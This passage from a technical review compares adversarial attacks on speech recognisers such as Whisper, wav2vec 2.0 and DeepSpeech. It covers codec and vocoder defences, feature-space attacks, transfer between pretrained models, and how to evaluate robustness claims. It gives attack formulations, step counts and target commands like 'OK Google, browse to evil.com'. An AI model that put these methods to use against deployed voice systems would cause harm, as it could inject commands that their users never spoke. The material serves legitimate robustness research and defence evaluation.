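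A large step can go wrong because the logarithm's gradient is reliable only over short distances. At a filter energy of 1, the gradient implies that adding 9 units of energy will raise the logarithm by 9, but it rises by only 2.3. An iterative attack avoids most of this error by recalculating the gradient after each small step.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the MFCCs from that of the LSTM layers, because DeepSpeech used both throughout. A researcher could separate them by running the single-step attack directly on the MFCCs, or by keeping the MFCCs and replacing the recurrent layers. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* offers indirect evidence that the failure doesn't require recurrent layers, since FGSM also failed to produce target sentences on Espresso, a Transformer. That result doesn't show that the features are the cause, because seven-step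 PGD failed too. Producing a whole new sentence may require more steps, whatever the front end.

### Neural codecs and a better gradient

Some preprocessing does block the gradient. A neural audio codec turns sound into vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. Further codebooks encode the remaining error, and a decoder rebuilds the audio. A tiny change to a vector usually leaves the nearest entry the same, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere.

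Prescott and colleagues placed three codecs, EnCodec, DAC and Mimi, in front of small versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. They ran untargeted attacks of 100 steps with three levels of sophistication:

1. Ordinary PGD ignores the codec while computing the perturbation.
2. An identity approximation runs the codec but computes the gradient as if the codec returned its input unchanged. (Carlini and Wagner had used the same trick successfully against MP3 compression.)
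3. A soft version of the codec replaces the nearest codebook entry with a weighted average of all entries.

In the soft version, two entries at squared distances of 1 and 2 from a vector start with weights of about 73% and 27%. Moving the vector shifts the weights, which gives the attacker a usable gradient. As the attack proceeds, the weights concentrate on the nearest entry until the soft codec behaves almost like the real one, which is always used for the final test.

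With a peak limit of 0.001, ordinary PGD raised Whisper's WER to 38.46% without a codec, but only to between 8.94% and 11.07% with one. With the identity approximation, WER was only 7.03% to 7.10%, even though the limit was five times as high. An attacker who knows about the codec and can use louder noise should not do worse, so this result suggests that the gradient was poor. The soft version did much more damage when the codec used a small or medium number of codebooks, and it largely removed the apparent advantage of a medium number. Prescott and colleagues did not tune this version for each codec, so a stronger attack may exist. All the attacks were untargeted, so they don't show whether an attacker could make Whisper output a chosen sentence when a codec is used.

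### Does rebuilding the audio remove the attack?

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* tests a vocoder as a defence. The vocoder computes log-mel features from the incoming audio and generates a new waveform from them, which the recogniser transcribes. Its developers trained it on 100,000 LibriSpeech recordings to produce realistic speech. The table gives the results under Qin and colleagues' attack.

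| Recogniser | Vocoder | Attacker includes vocoder | Ground-truth WER | Target WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2 | no | – | 102.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSpeech 2 | yes | no | 48.0% | 101.8% |
| Espresso | no | – | 102.6% | 4.0% |
| Espresso | yes | no | 37.4% | 100.1% |
| DeepSpeech 2, noise-trained | no | – | 97.2% | 82.6% |
| DeepSpeech 2, noise-trained | yes | no | 37.2% | 102.4% |
| DeepSpeech 2, noise-trained | yes | yes | 97.6% | 93.0% |

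The vocoder kept the target sentence out of both recognisers' transcripts and restored many of the spoken words when the attacker ignored the defence. It also raised the WER on ordinary speech from 10.9% to 14.1% for DeepSpeech 2 and from 4.4% to 5.3% for Espresso.

When the attacker also computed gradients through the vocoder, the recogniser again got nearly all the spoken words wrong, with a ground-truth WER of 97.6%. The targeted attack still failed, with a target WER of 93.0%, but the vocoder accounts for only about ten percentage points of that. The test used the noise-trained DeepSpeech 2, whose target WER was already 82.6% without a vocoder. A longer or louder attack might have succeeded. Nobody has reported the same test on Espresso, where the attack worked much better when there was no defence.

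A vocoder doesn't necessarily remove a perturbation, because log-mel features can carry it. If the vocoder's output had exactly the same log-mel features as the attacked audio, a recogniser that uses those features would make the same mistake. Any protection has to come from differences between the two sets of features, which can arise because the vocoder tends to produce something closer to clean speech.

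The protection from simpler filters may also depend on what the attacker knows. *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features* (2021) removed fast variations and frequencies above 7 kHz. This significantly reduced the success of targeted attacks on small-vocabulary recognisers, but the attacks did not take the filtering into account. *WaveGuard* (2021) argues that transformations may be harder to bypass in speech than in images, because the attacker needs the right output at every time step, both with and without the transformation. The codec study gives reason for caution about this argument, because a transformation can look much more protective than it is when tested against a weak attack.

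### Perturbing features instead of samples

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* turns a vocoder into part of the attack. The attacker first computes features E(x) with WavLM, a large pretrained speech network, then changes them and uses a vocoder V to generate the adversarial recording:

x′ = V(E(x) + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ 0.1 · ‖E(x)‖

The attack adjusts the perturbation δ over 50 steps to make the correct transcript less probable on the small Whisper model. Its loss also penalises sudden changes between neighbouring features and extra energy above 6 kHz, both of which can cause audible artefacts. The attacker doesn't account for any defence.

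| Preprocessing | WER, PGD on the waveform | WER, attack on features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.06% | 75.43% |
| Low-pass filter | 16.28% | 68.39% |
| WaveGuard | 15.47% | 57.03% |
| AudioPure (regenerates the audio) | 8.38% | 70.86% |

The defences removed most of the effect of ordinary PGD but little of the effect of the feature attack. Without the attack term in the loss, the WER was only 6.6%, so generating new audio did not cause the errors. Ten volunteers judged 86% of the pairs of original and altered recordings indistinguishable, and their transcripts of the altered recordings had a WER of 5.47%.

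These results show that a defence can remove one kind of perturbation and leave the recogniser vulnerable to another. However, the attack is untargeted, and its limit on δ applies to features, so that limit can't be converted into the decibel limits of a waveform attack.

### Making the attack audible

Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, accept that attacks will succeed and try to make people notice them. Their front end for Kaldi keeps only frequencies between 200 and 7,000 Hz. It then compares the level S(t, k) at each time and frequency with the hearing threshold H(t, k), and sets the component to zero unless

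S(t, k) > H(t, k) + Φ

With Φ = 0, the filter removes only what the hearing model treats as inaudible, and higher values also remove some audible sound. Eisenhofer and colleagues retrained the recogniser for each setting. The WER on ordinary speech was 5.90% for the original Kaldi system, 6.10% with Φ = 0 and 7.83% with Φ = 14. Without retraining, Kaldi's WER on filtered speech rose to 8.74%, so the original system had relied partly on sounds that people can't hear.

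The attacker knew about both filters and included them when computing the gradient. Each attack tried to make the recogniser transcribe a five-second recording as "send secret financial report", with up to 2,000 iterations at each of four step sizes (learning rates). For each of 50 recordings, the table uses the successful attack with the quietest noise. A negative segmental SNR means the noise has more energy than the speech.

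| System | Successes | Mean segmental SNR of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, attack without hearing thresholds | 50/50 | 5.80 dB |
| Kaldi, attack with hearing thresholds | 37/50 | 8.71 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50/50 | 3.36 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46/50 | −4.71 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27/50 | −7.14 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2/50 | −15.62 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0/50 | – |

Removing only inaudible sound stopped none of the attacks, and the attack noise was just 2.4 dB louder than in the plain attack on Kaldi. Stronger filtering had a much larger effect. The paper's headline figure of 24.33 dB is the difference between 8.71 dB and −15.62 dB, so it is based on two successful attacks.

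Those two attacks used the two largest learning rates, which also produced very loud noise on the original Kaldi. At the same learning rates, the systems differ by only 4 to 5 dB. Most of the reported gap therefore arises because smaller learning rates no longer worked. An attack that reduces the noise after it first succeeds, as Carlini and Wagner's does, might have narrowed the gap.

Blocked gradients may also explain some of the failures. No gradient passes through components that the filter has set to zero, so if a component is 5 dB below the cut-off, the attacker cannot tell that raising it by 6 dB would bring it back and perhaps help produce the target. Using a smooth version of the filter during the optimisation would test this, much as the soft codec did.

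Eisenhofer and colleagues also asked 355 people to rate the sound quality of attacks on Kaldi and on three versions of Dompteur, and concluded that the attacks on Dompteur were clearly audible. In a separate test, they narrowed the frequency range without using the hearing thresholds. The attack succeeded on 18 of 20 recordings with a range of 300 to 7,000 Hz and on 11 of 20 with a range of 300 to 3,000 Hz. The noise in the successful attacks was about equally loud for both ranges.

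### The same recogniser with different features

Dompteur changes only the front end of a hybrid system. Shah and Raj did the same for an end-to-end recogniser, but tried a wider range of features. They trained a Conformer on LibriSpeech with each feature set, keeping the rest of the recipe as similar as possible. They then ran Qin and colleagues' targeted attack on ten recordings, without an external language model.

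| Features | WER without attack | Target WER | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-mel | 5.25% | 6.62% | 21.3 dB |
| Logarithm of the spectrum, no mel filters | 4.66% | 3.68% | 15.0 dB |
| Gammatone filters, cube root | 4.65% | 13.24% | 15.2 dB |
| Spectrum without masked frequencies | 5.71% | 19.12% | 10.8 dB |
| Difference of gammatones, cube root | 5.27% | 0% | 8.6 dB |

Gammatone filters imitate the frequency response of the inner ear. The last feature set subtracts a wider version of each filter from the original, so energy at neighbouring frequencies reduces that filter's output. All ten attacks on these features succeeded, but their noise had over four times the amplitude of that used against log-mel features. The WER on ordinary speech was almost the same.

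With a larger encoder, a Branchformer, the gap between the same two sets of features was 11.5 dB. Changing the encoder but keeping the features changed the result by only 4 to 5 dB. Features can therefore matter as much as the decoder. Olivier and Raj, using another attack, found differences of 3 and 9 dB between decoders. Removing the mel filters gave the network more detail, yet the attack then needed noise 6 dB louder, so discarding information does not in itself protect a recogniser.

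The attack may exaggerate the advantage of some features. It hides noise where louder speech masks it, and features that imitate hearing suppress sound in the same places. It also minimises audibility rather than the SNR in the table. An attack without a masking penalty could show smaller differences, although untargeted PGD also did the least damage to the difference-of-gammatones features and the most to log-mel. Shah and Raj suspect gradient masking in the spectrum without masked frequencies, because attacks on it had the highest target WER even though attacks on other features needed louder noise.

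Shah and Raj left MFCCs out of both attacks because their MFCC model was too inaccurate on ordinary speech, and they did not include a learned waveform front end. Their results therefore can't show whether DeepSpeech's MFCCs make it harder to attack than a model with log-mel features. Abdullah and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, found that MFCCs and the type of input affect whether a targeted attack transfers to another model. But an attack that doesn't transfer can still be easy to compute directly on each model, so this finding doesn't show whether MFCCs make white-box attacks harder.

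## Do the differences persist in large pretrained recognisers?

Large pretrained recognisers still using CTC or attention show no clear difference between the two designs, although none of the experiments put both decoders on the same pretrained encoder. White-box attacks succeed with similarly quiet noise on wav2vec 2.0, which usually has a CTC output, and on Whisper, which has an attention decoder. Results vary more between Whisper models of different sizes and training languages than between the two designs. Pretraining has a much clearer effect on transfer, which is when a recording made to fool one recogniser also fools another.

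### Two ways to pretrain a recogniser

wav2vec 2.0 first learns from recordings without transcripts, a method known as self-supervised pretraining. Convolutional layers turn the waveform into vectors, the training procedure hides some of them, and a Transformer learns to predict the hidden parts from the sound around them. Developers then add an output layer for characters and fine-tune the network on transcribed speech with the CTC loss. The base version has 90 million parameters and the large one 300 million. HuBERT, Data2Vec and WavLM have almost the same architecture but different pretraining tasks. HuBERT, for example, predicts which cluster of similar sounds a hidden part belongs to.

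OpenAI trained Whisper on recordings that already had transcripts. The labels are weak because OpenAI collected them in bulk instead of having the speech carefully transcribed. The English-only models were trained on 438,000 hours of speech, and the multilingual models on those plus another 243,000 hours. LibriSpeech, the training set for most of the recognisers discussed so far, has 960 hours. Whisper models range from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters.

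### wav2vec 2.0 under white-box attack

Olivier and Raj included three wav2vec 2.0 models in their comparison of CTC and attention, with the same Carlini-Wagner attack on 100 recordings.

| Model | Transcribed speech for fine-tuning | WER without attack | Success rate | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100 hours | 6.27% | 100% | 35 dB |
| Base | 960 hours | 3.53% | 100% | 35 dB |
| Large | 960 hours | 2.85% | 100% | 32 dB |

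The Transformers without self-supervised pretraining had SNRs of 40 dB with CTC and 37 dB with attention. Attacks on the wav2vec 2.0 models therefore needed noise 5 to 8 dB louder than attacks on the other Transformer with CTC, but far quieter than attacks on the LSTM models. Pretraining may not explain the difference between the Transformers, because wav2vec 2.0 also differs in having a learned front end and outputting characters. The amount of transcribed speech made no difference to the SNR.

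The genetic attack, which needs no gradients, also did less damage to wav2vec 2.0 than to the other models. At an SNR of 20 dB, it raised the WER by 7 to 13 percentage points for wav2vec 2.0 and by 15 to 20 for the others. This makes gradient masking a somewhat less likely explanation for the louder noise.

### Whisper by size and language

A few months later, Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, attacked all the Whisper models then available. The target was always "OK Google, browse to evil.com". The usual Carlini-Wagner attack had trouble with Whisper, mainly because the first token of the target was hard to produce. They therefore counted that token's loss twice:

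ℓ = (2ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_L) / (L + 1)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th of L target tokens. The extra weight goes where a failure costs an attention decoder most. (Attacks that end Whisper's transcript early exploit the same first token.)

The attack ran for up to 2,000 steps on each of 17 LibriSpeech recordings.

| Size | Parameters | Successes, English-only | SNR, English-only | Successes, multilingual | SNR, multilingual |
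|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 39 million | 16 | 41.3 dB | 14 | 36.6 dB |
| base | 74 million | 17 | 38.7 dB | 13 | 35.1 dB |
| small | 244 million | 14 | 40.0 dB | 9 | 32.0 dB |
| medium | 769 million | 13 | 40.5 dB | 11 | 29.5 dB |
| large | 1,550 million | – | – | 14 | 26.6 dB |

The same attack succeeded on all 17 recordings against SpeechBrain's attention-based Transformer, at 37 dB. Slightly quieter noise was enough against the English-only Whisper models, even though they were trained on several hundred times as much speech.

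The multilingual models were harder to attack at every size. The adversarial noise was 4 to 5 dB louder for tiny and base, 8 dB for small and 11 dB for medium. Depth can't explain this, since the two medium models have the same number of parameters. Olivier and Raj suggest that multilingual training itself adds some robustness. The perturbation may also have sometimes changed the language Whisper detected, causing attacks with an English target to fail, but Olivier and Raj did not test this.

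Conclusions about size are less secure. With 17 recordings, each success changes the rate by about six percentage points. The attack also penalised loud noise four times as heavily for models of size small and above as for tiny and base, which may have reduced its success rate on the larger models. Only attacks with an SNR above 30 dB were supposed to count as successful, yet the average SNRs for the two largest multilingual models are below 30 dB. Either the rule did not apply to these models or the averages include unsuccessful attempts.

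Later work suggests that these failures can be overcome. In the 2026 four-model comparison, the Carlini-Wagner attack ran for twice as many steps and succeeded against Whisper on 92 to 100% of recordings.

### Disruption and random noise

Larger models did withstand untargeted attacks better. Olivier and Raj ran 200 steps of PGD on 75 recordings and compared the damage with that from white noise as strong as the speech.

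| Model | WER, white noise at 0 dB SNR | WER, PGD at 35 dB SNR |
|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain Transformer | 89.1% | 75.9% |
| Whisper tiny, multilingual | 93.2% | 103% |
| Whisper small, multilingual | 52.0% | 75.4% |
| Whisper large, multilingual | 32.6% | 45.3% |

The small Whisper model is similar in size and ordinary accuracy to the SpeechBrain model. It handled white noise much better, but PGD damaged both equally. Whisper's varied training data had made it more robust to noise in general, but not to noise computed to attack it. The large Whisper model still got more than half the words right under PGD, although a longer attack might have done more damage.

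Multilingual models also have a weak point that an English-only recogniser lacks. Before transcribing, they choose one language, and every later token depends on that choice, which is easier to attack than a whole sentence. Olivier and Raj needed only 30 steps of PGD to make the medium model detect the wrong language, at an SNR of 45 dB. The WER rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which are rare in the training data, and to at least 75% for Czech, Danish and Indonesian. Adding the same fixed noise to every recording, at about 40 dB, still raised the WER by 20 to 40 points.

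### Transfer between supervised models

All the results so far assume that the attacker has access to the recogniser they are attacking. In a transfer test, the attacker computes the perturbation on one recogniser (the source) and feeds the perturbed audio to another (the receiver).

Olivier and Raj tested both a targeted and an untargeted attack in this way. A low target WER or a high ground-truth WER means that the attack transferred.

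| Source | Receiver | Target WER, Carlini-Wagner | Ground-truth WER, PGD at 25 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with CTC | same LSTM encoder with attention | 85.8% | 121% |
| LSTM with CTC | Transformer with attention | 108% | 34.28% |
| Transformer with CTC | LSTM with attention | 95.83% | 14.13% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 48.15% | 80.01% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 61.11% | 84.38% |
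| wav2vec 2.0 large | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 62.65% | 37.46% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 large | 91.4% | 45.89% |

The first row is the most informative about the choice of decoder because both recognisers use the same encoder. The untargeted attack carried over completely from one to the other, but the target sentence mostly did not. Producing a chosen sentence requires the encoder to output vectors that suit a particular decoder.

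*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* had found equally little targeted transfer between DeepSpeech 2 (CTC) and Espresso (attention). Both white-box attacks worked well, but when the researchers tested each model on the recordings made to attack the other, the target WER was 99.5% for DeepSpeech 2 and 102.3% for Espresso.

DeepSpeech 2 had a ground-truth WER of 81.2% on recordings made to attack Espresso, while Espresso had a WER of only 17.9% on recordings made to attack DeepSpeech 2. This gap does not show that CTC is the more fragile design, because the attack on Espresso started from a limit 75 times as high. The paper mentions loudness as a possible reason for the damage to DeepSpeech 2.

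### What a shared pretrained encoder changes

The two wav2vec 2.0 base models in the table started from the same pretrained encoder, and about half of the target's words carried over in one direction. The wav2vec 2.0 noise transferred better than the noise for the LSTM with CTC, even though it was quieter relative to the speech. Its average SNR was 35 dB, compared with 23 dB for the LSTM, which means its relative amplitude was about a quarter as large.

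An attacker may not even need a finished recogniser. Olivier and Raj also computed perturbations on the pretrained base encoder alone, before anyone had trained it to transcribe. With c(x) for the encoder's output, the attack was

maximise ‖c(x + d) − c(x)‖² over d, subject to a limit on d

It uses no transcript and no CTC loss, and only tries to move the vectors as far as possible from where they were.

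| Receiver | WER without attack | WER at 30 dB | WER at 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 6.27% | 28.64% | 82.28% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 3.53% | 48.79% | 96.36% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 2.85% | 3.4% | 9.95% |
| Transformer with CTC | 5.88% | 6.31% | 12.85% |
| Transformer with attention | 4.11% | 4.13% | 8.43% |

Only the two recognisers built on that encoder failed badly. The large wav2vec 2.0 model, which has its own pretrained encoder, was hardly affected, so a similar design and pretraining method were not enough for this attack to succeed.

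By October 2026, Whisper had shown the same weakness. *TransferBreaker* covers recognisers that organisations fine-tune from public models and keep private. It computed untargeted perturbations on the public versions of two Whisper models and two models of the wav2vec 2.0 type, then tested them on versions fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. At an SNR of at least 27 dB, the average WER rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. The vulnerability persisted after as much as 1,000 hours of fine-tuning. Starting from a public model therefore exposed recognisers with either type of decoder, at least to untargeted attacks.

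### Pretraining without shared parameters

Olivier and colleagues designed their attack to transfer to other models. They combined two source models and kept the noise limit fixed throughout the 10,000 steps, because lowering it leaves a perturbation that only just works on its source. They also left on dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, so that the perturbation could not depend on any one part.

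Six other self-supervised CTC models with similar pretraining data output between 50% and 81% of the target's words at an SNR of 30 dB. These figures include a language model where one was available. Two models with different pretraining data output about 20%, and three attention models trained only on transcribed speech output 6 to 7%.

The deciding factor appears to be self-supervised pretraining rather than the difference between CTC and attention, because a CTC recogniser without such pretraining also reached only 7.5%. This evidence comes from a single model with a WER of 21.7% on ordinary speech, so Olivier and colleagues also trained wav2vec 2.0 from scratch. Attacks made on pretrained versions failed on these models too, although the architecture and the CTC output were the same.

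Their explanation is that pretrained models share more features. Speech contains a lot of redundant information, so two recognisers trained only to transcribe can rely on different parts of it. A model trained to predict hidden stretches of the input must learn much more of this information, so two such models should overlap more. A long target needs many features to work together, so it should require more overlap than a simple change. In a small experiment with five Conformers that differed only in random seed, noise meant to add "But" to the start of the transcript transferred in 18% of cases on average. *SoK* (2020), an overview of attacks on speech and speaker recognition, had tested full target sentences on copies of DeepSpeech 2, and Olivier and colleagues put the transfer rate there at 0%. They did not measure the feature overlap itself, which they consider difficult.

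*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) puts less weight on similarity between models. It suggests that perturbations that fail to transfer may be overfitted to their source model, and cites CommanderSong, whose noise-resistant recordings transferred from Kaldi to the commercial service iFlytek. The dropout results partly support this, since without dropout the attack worked faster on its source model but no longer transferred. But dropout did not make attacks transfer to models without pretraining, so overfitting cannot be the whole explanation.

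### Two 2026 papers on CTC and Whisper

Two papers from June 2026 seem to disagree about whether attacks can pass between CTC models and Whisper.

| | Xie and colleagues | *Beyond Waveform Robustness* |
|---|---|---|
| Source | wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT with CTC | Whisper small |
| Receiver | Whisper small | wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT with CTC |
| Goal | any wrong transcript | any wrong transcript |
| What the attack changes | three seconds of the waveform, at 20 dB SNR | features of the whole recording, turned back into audio by a vocoder |
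| WER on the source | 11 to 36% | 75.43% |
| WER on the receiver | 4.1 to 5.3% | 42.12% and 39.80% |

Xie and colleagues found that their noise transferred between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, raising WER from 2% to between 4 and 19%. It had almost no effect on Whisper, whose WER on the clean recordings was already about 4%. Four versions of the attack gave the same result, including one that used a single fixed noise for all recordings and one that used the true words of the attacked passage. Xie and colleagues conclude that Whisper's architecture, not the design of the attack, prevents the transfer.

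The four versions rule out a fault in any one of them, but they cannot isolate the effect of architecture, because Whisper also differs from the CTC models in its front end, output tokens and training data. Xie and colleagues list several of these differences as possible reasons. The transfer results of Olivier and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with a general barrier to transfer. Their noise, made on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, gave the three attention models WERs of 63 to 91% at 30 dB, although it rarely produced the target sentence. Oddly, louder noise at 22 dB did less damage to two of the three. However, they optimised the noise for each recording and applied it to the whole recording, and the attention models were trained on only 960 hours of speech. Whisper's resistance could therefore come from its training data, or from an attack that was too weak to transfer.

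*Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports transfer in the opposite direction, from Whisper to CTC models, so its success does not contradict the failure on Whisper. Its ordinary waveform attacks also mostly transferred poorly, which agrees with Xie and colleagues. Only the attack on features transferred well. That attack changes the features of WavLM, which is closely related to both CTC models, and this may have steered it towards features that they use. The natural test would be to attack WavLM features with a CTC model as the source and Whisper as the receiver, but neither paper includes it.

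### Why failed transfer is no sign of robustness

Suppose a recording had only two samples. For a small perturbation, the change in a model's loss is roughly the gradient multiplied by the perturbation. If the gradient is (1, 0) for model A and (0, 1) for model B, lowering the first sample by 0.1 reduces A's loss by 0.1 and leaves B's unchanged. Lowering the second sample by 0.1 reduces only B's loss, by the same amount. The models are equally easy to attack, yet neither attack transfers. A real recording has tens of thousands of samples, so two models can differ in many more ways in which samples they are sensitive to.

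The wav2vec 2.0 models that Olivier and colleagues trained from scratch show this in practice. The table gives the share of the target's characters that the attack reproduced correctly. Two random sentences agree on 15 to 20% of their characters by this measure, so values below that range mean that the attack failed.

| Model under attack | Attack computed on the model itself | Attack from pretrained base model | Attack from base model without pretraining |
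|---|---|---|---|
| Base, pretrained | 96.4% | – | 2.6% |
| Large, pretrained on 960 hours | 67.0% | 44.6% | 2.4% |
| Large, pretrained on 60,000 hours | 97.1% | 29.2% | 2.6% |
| Base, no pretraining | 99.6% | 7.8% | – |
| Large, no pretraining | 99.9% | 8.1% | 22.9% |

Attacks computed on the models themselves succeeded almost completely on the two models without pretraining, and more reliably than on any of the pretrained ones. Yet these two would rank as the safest in the table if judged only by attacks transferred from the pretrained model.

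A transferred attack can help show whether a white-box attack was weak. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* reports that, at a peak limit of 0.001, Espresso had a WER of 7.9% under a white-box PGD attack and 8.0% under perturbations made for DeepSpeech 2. An attacker with Espresso's gradients should do clearly better than one without them, so the white-box attack was probably weak. This fits the other signs of gradient masking in Espresso.

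White-box attacks raise Whisper small's WER far more than transferred attacks do. Noise transferred from CTC models at an SNR of 20 dB left its WER at no more than 5.3%. A white-box PGD attack on the multilingual version of Whisper small raised WER to 75.4% at 35 dB, with less than a fifth of the noise amplitude, although that noise covered the whole recording instead of three seconds.

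## What can a comparison of architectures show?

A comparison of two speech recognisers can support three different claims, and each one needs more evidence than the one before it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This attack did worse on model A than on model B. | the same recordings and targets for both, and enough of them to rule out chance |
| Model A needs a larger perturbation than model B. | one measure of size for both, and good reason to think that a better attack would not reverse the order |
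| The architecture of A is inherently harder to attack. | several trained models of each architecture that differ in nothing else |

A successful attack shows that one perturbation works, but not that a quieter one would fail. If an attack succeeds at an SNR of 20 dB, the quietest perturbation that works may be much quieter than that. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry for defences, where one successful attack is enough to break a defence but its developer has to show that no attack can succeed. Claiming that a model can only be fooled by louder noise is like claiming that a defence works, because a stronger attack could disprove either claim, so the literature on testing defences applies here too.

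### How much could be chance

Olivier and Raj tested 100 recordings on the LSTM encoder and found success rates of 66% for attention and 91% for CTC. The 95% intervals, by Wilson's method for proportions, are about 56 to 75% for attention and 84 to 95% for CTC. They don't overlap, so the choice of recordings is unlikely to explain the difference.

Success rates of 80% and 90% would be less clear, because their intervals are 71 to 87% and 83 to 94%. If both attacks used the same recordings, the results for each recording can show whether this difference is strong or weak evidence. Suppose the attack on B failed on ten recordings and the attack on A failed on the same ten plus ten more. The results would then differ on ten recordings, all in the same direction, which would happen by chance about once in 500 cases. If the failures did not overlap, the results would differ on 30 recordings, split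 20 to 10, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about once in ten cases.

Testing several targets on the same recording adds less information than testing each on a new recording, because a clip that is hard to attack with one target is probably hard to attack with others. Carlini and Wagner's 1,000 pairs came from 100 clips with ten targets each. If the correlation between targets on the same clip were 0.5, the 1,000 pairs would give as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 180, independent pairs.

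Attacking more recordings also doesn't show how much a result depends on the training run. A study with one trained model per decoder has a sample of one for each architecture, however many clips it attacks. Pizarro and colleagues' three versions of one recurrent design differed by 4 dB, so suppose the standard deviation between training runs is 2 dB. The 95% interval for the difference between two decoders is then about ±4.5 dB with three runs of each, ±2.9 dB with five and ±1.9 dB with ten. Three runs of each would be enough to confirm a difference of 9 dB but not one of 3 dB.

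### When every attack succeeds

When attacks succeed 100% of the time on both models, as they did on DeepSpeech and Lingvo, the success rates can't show which model is harder to attack, and only the size of the perturbation is left to rank them by. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can hide a difference between two image classifiers, a convolutional network and a Transformer of similar size and accuracy. With a limit of 0.001 on the change to each pixel, the convolutional network classified 17.8% of the attacked images correctly and the Transformer 22.1%. With a limit about 16 times as high, both scored 0%.

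*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends plotting attack success rate against perturbation size. For attacks without a fixed limit on perturbation size, it recommends reporting the mean or median perturbation instead of the success rate.

The mean is misleading when some attacks fail. Suppose attacks on model A succeed on three of five recordings, at SNRs of 40, 35 and 30 dB, and attacks on model B succeed on all five, at 34, 33, 32, 31 and 30 dB. The mean over successful attacks is 35 dB for A and 32 dB for B, so attacks on A seem to need quieter noise, but only because the mean leaves out A's two hardest recordings. If each failure is counted as needing louder noise than any success, the medians are 30 dB for A and 32 dB for B, and A is harder to attack.

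### Loudness figures that cannot be converted

A peak limit says little about energy. If one perturbation has 10,000 samples at the peak level and another has only one, their peaks are equal, but the first has 100 times the root of the summed squares. That is a difference of 20 log₁₀(100) = 40 dB. In general, a perturbation of N samples satisfies

max |d| ≤ ‖d‖ ≤ √N · max |d|

so a published peak leaves the energy uncertain by up to 10 log₁₀ N decibels. For ten seconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second, that is 52 dB, far more than any difference between decoders.

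Another problem with a limit on the total size ‖d‖ is that the noise level it allows depends on the length of the recording. If a given limit results in an SNR of 17 dB for a five-second recording, it results in 23 dB for a 20-second recording with the same typical loudness. Two studies that apply the same limit to clips of different lengths therefore allow different noise levels.

These measures are easy to confuse. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021) cites Carlini and Wagner as reporting SNRs of 30 to 40 dB, but the Carlini and Wagner figures that fit this range, −31 and −38 dB, are peak distortions. Researchers can avoid this confusion by publishing the altered audio, so that others can compute any measure from it.

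### Attacks that stop too early

If an attack is still improving at its last step, as Das and Chau's attack on the attention decoder was, it gives only an upper bound on the size of the perturbation needed.

The effect can be large. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) re-examined an image defence that its developers had tested with ten steps of PGD. The defended model classified 48% of images correctly under that attack, but none when the attack ran for 100 steps.

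Pintor and colleagues also propose a numerical test for convergence. Let L(i) be the lowest loss found up to step i of an attack with n steps. The test computes

D = [ L(n − 10) − L(n) ] / [ highest L − lowest L ]

and flags the attack if D is at least 1%. If the loss has fallen from 100 to 20 and was at 22 ten steps before the end, D is 2/80, or 2.5%, and the attack needs more steps.

The window of ten steps suits image attacks of about 100 steps, but it is too short for most attacks on speech. If the loss falls at a constant rate over 5,000 steps, only 0.2% of the total drop occurs in the last ten. The test would pass this attack even though the attack is far from convergence. A window covering the last tenth of the run would include 10% of the drop, so the test would flag the attack.

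Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of attack steps and checking whether the results improve. They also point out that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Speed can still matter to an attacker with little time, but then the comparison should report computing time, because a step can take longer on one decoder than on another.

Using the same attack settings on every model can also make a comparison unfair, because a step size that suits CTC may be too large for an attention decoder. Olivier and Raj kept the number of steps and most other settings the same for all models, which is good practice for comparing attacks as they stand. Carlini and colleagues warn that no attack is the strongest on every model and that some settings change success rates by orders of magnitude. To find out which model needs more noise, researchers should put equal effort into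 tuning the attack on each model, even if the settings end up different.

Researchers comparing architectures should also count a recording as successfully attacked if any of their attacks succeeds on it. If one attack succeeds on recordings 1 to 6 of ten and another on recordings 5 to 10, each has a success rate of 60%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on all ten. The attacks must have the same goal, so this method cannot resolve the contradictory rankings that Olivier and Raj got from untargeted PGD and the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack.

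### How to detect gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. They distinguish three causes:

- A component has no derivative, or rounding errors make the gradient wrong.
- The model behaves randomly, so a single gradient is a poor estimate.
- The computation is very deep, and the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows out of control on its way back.

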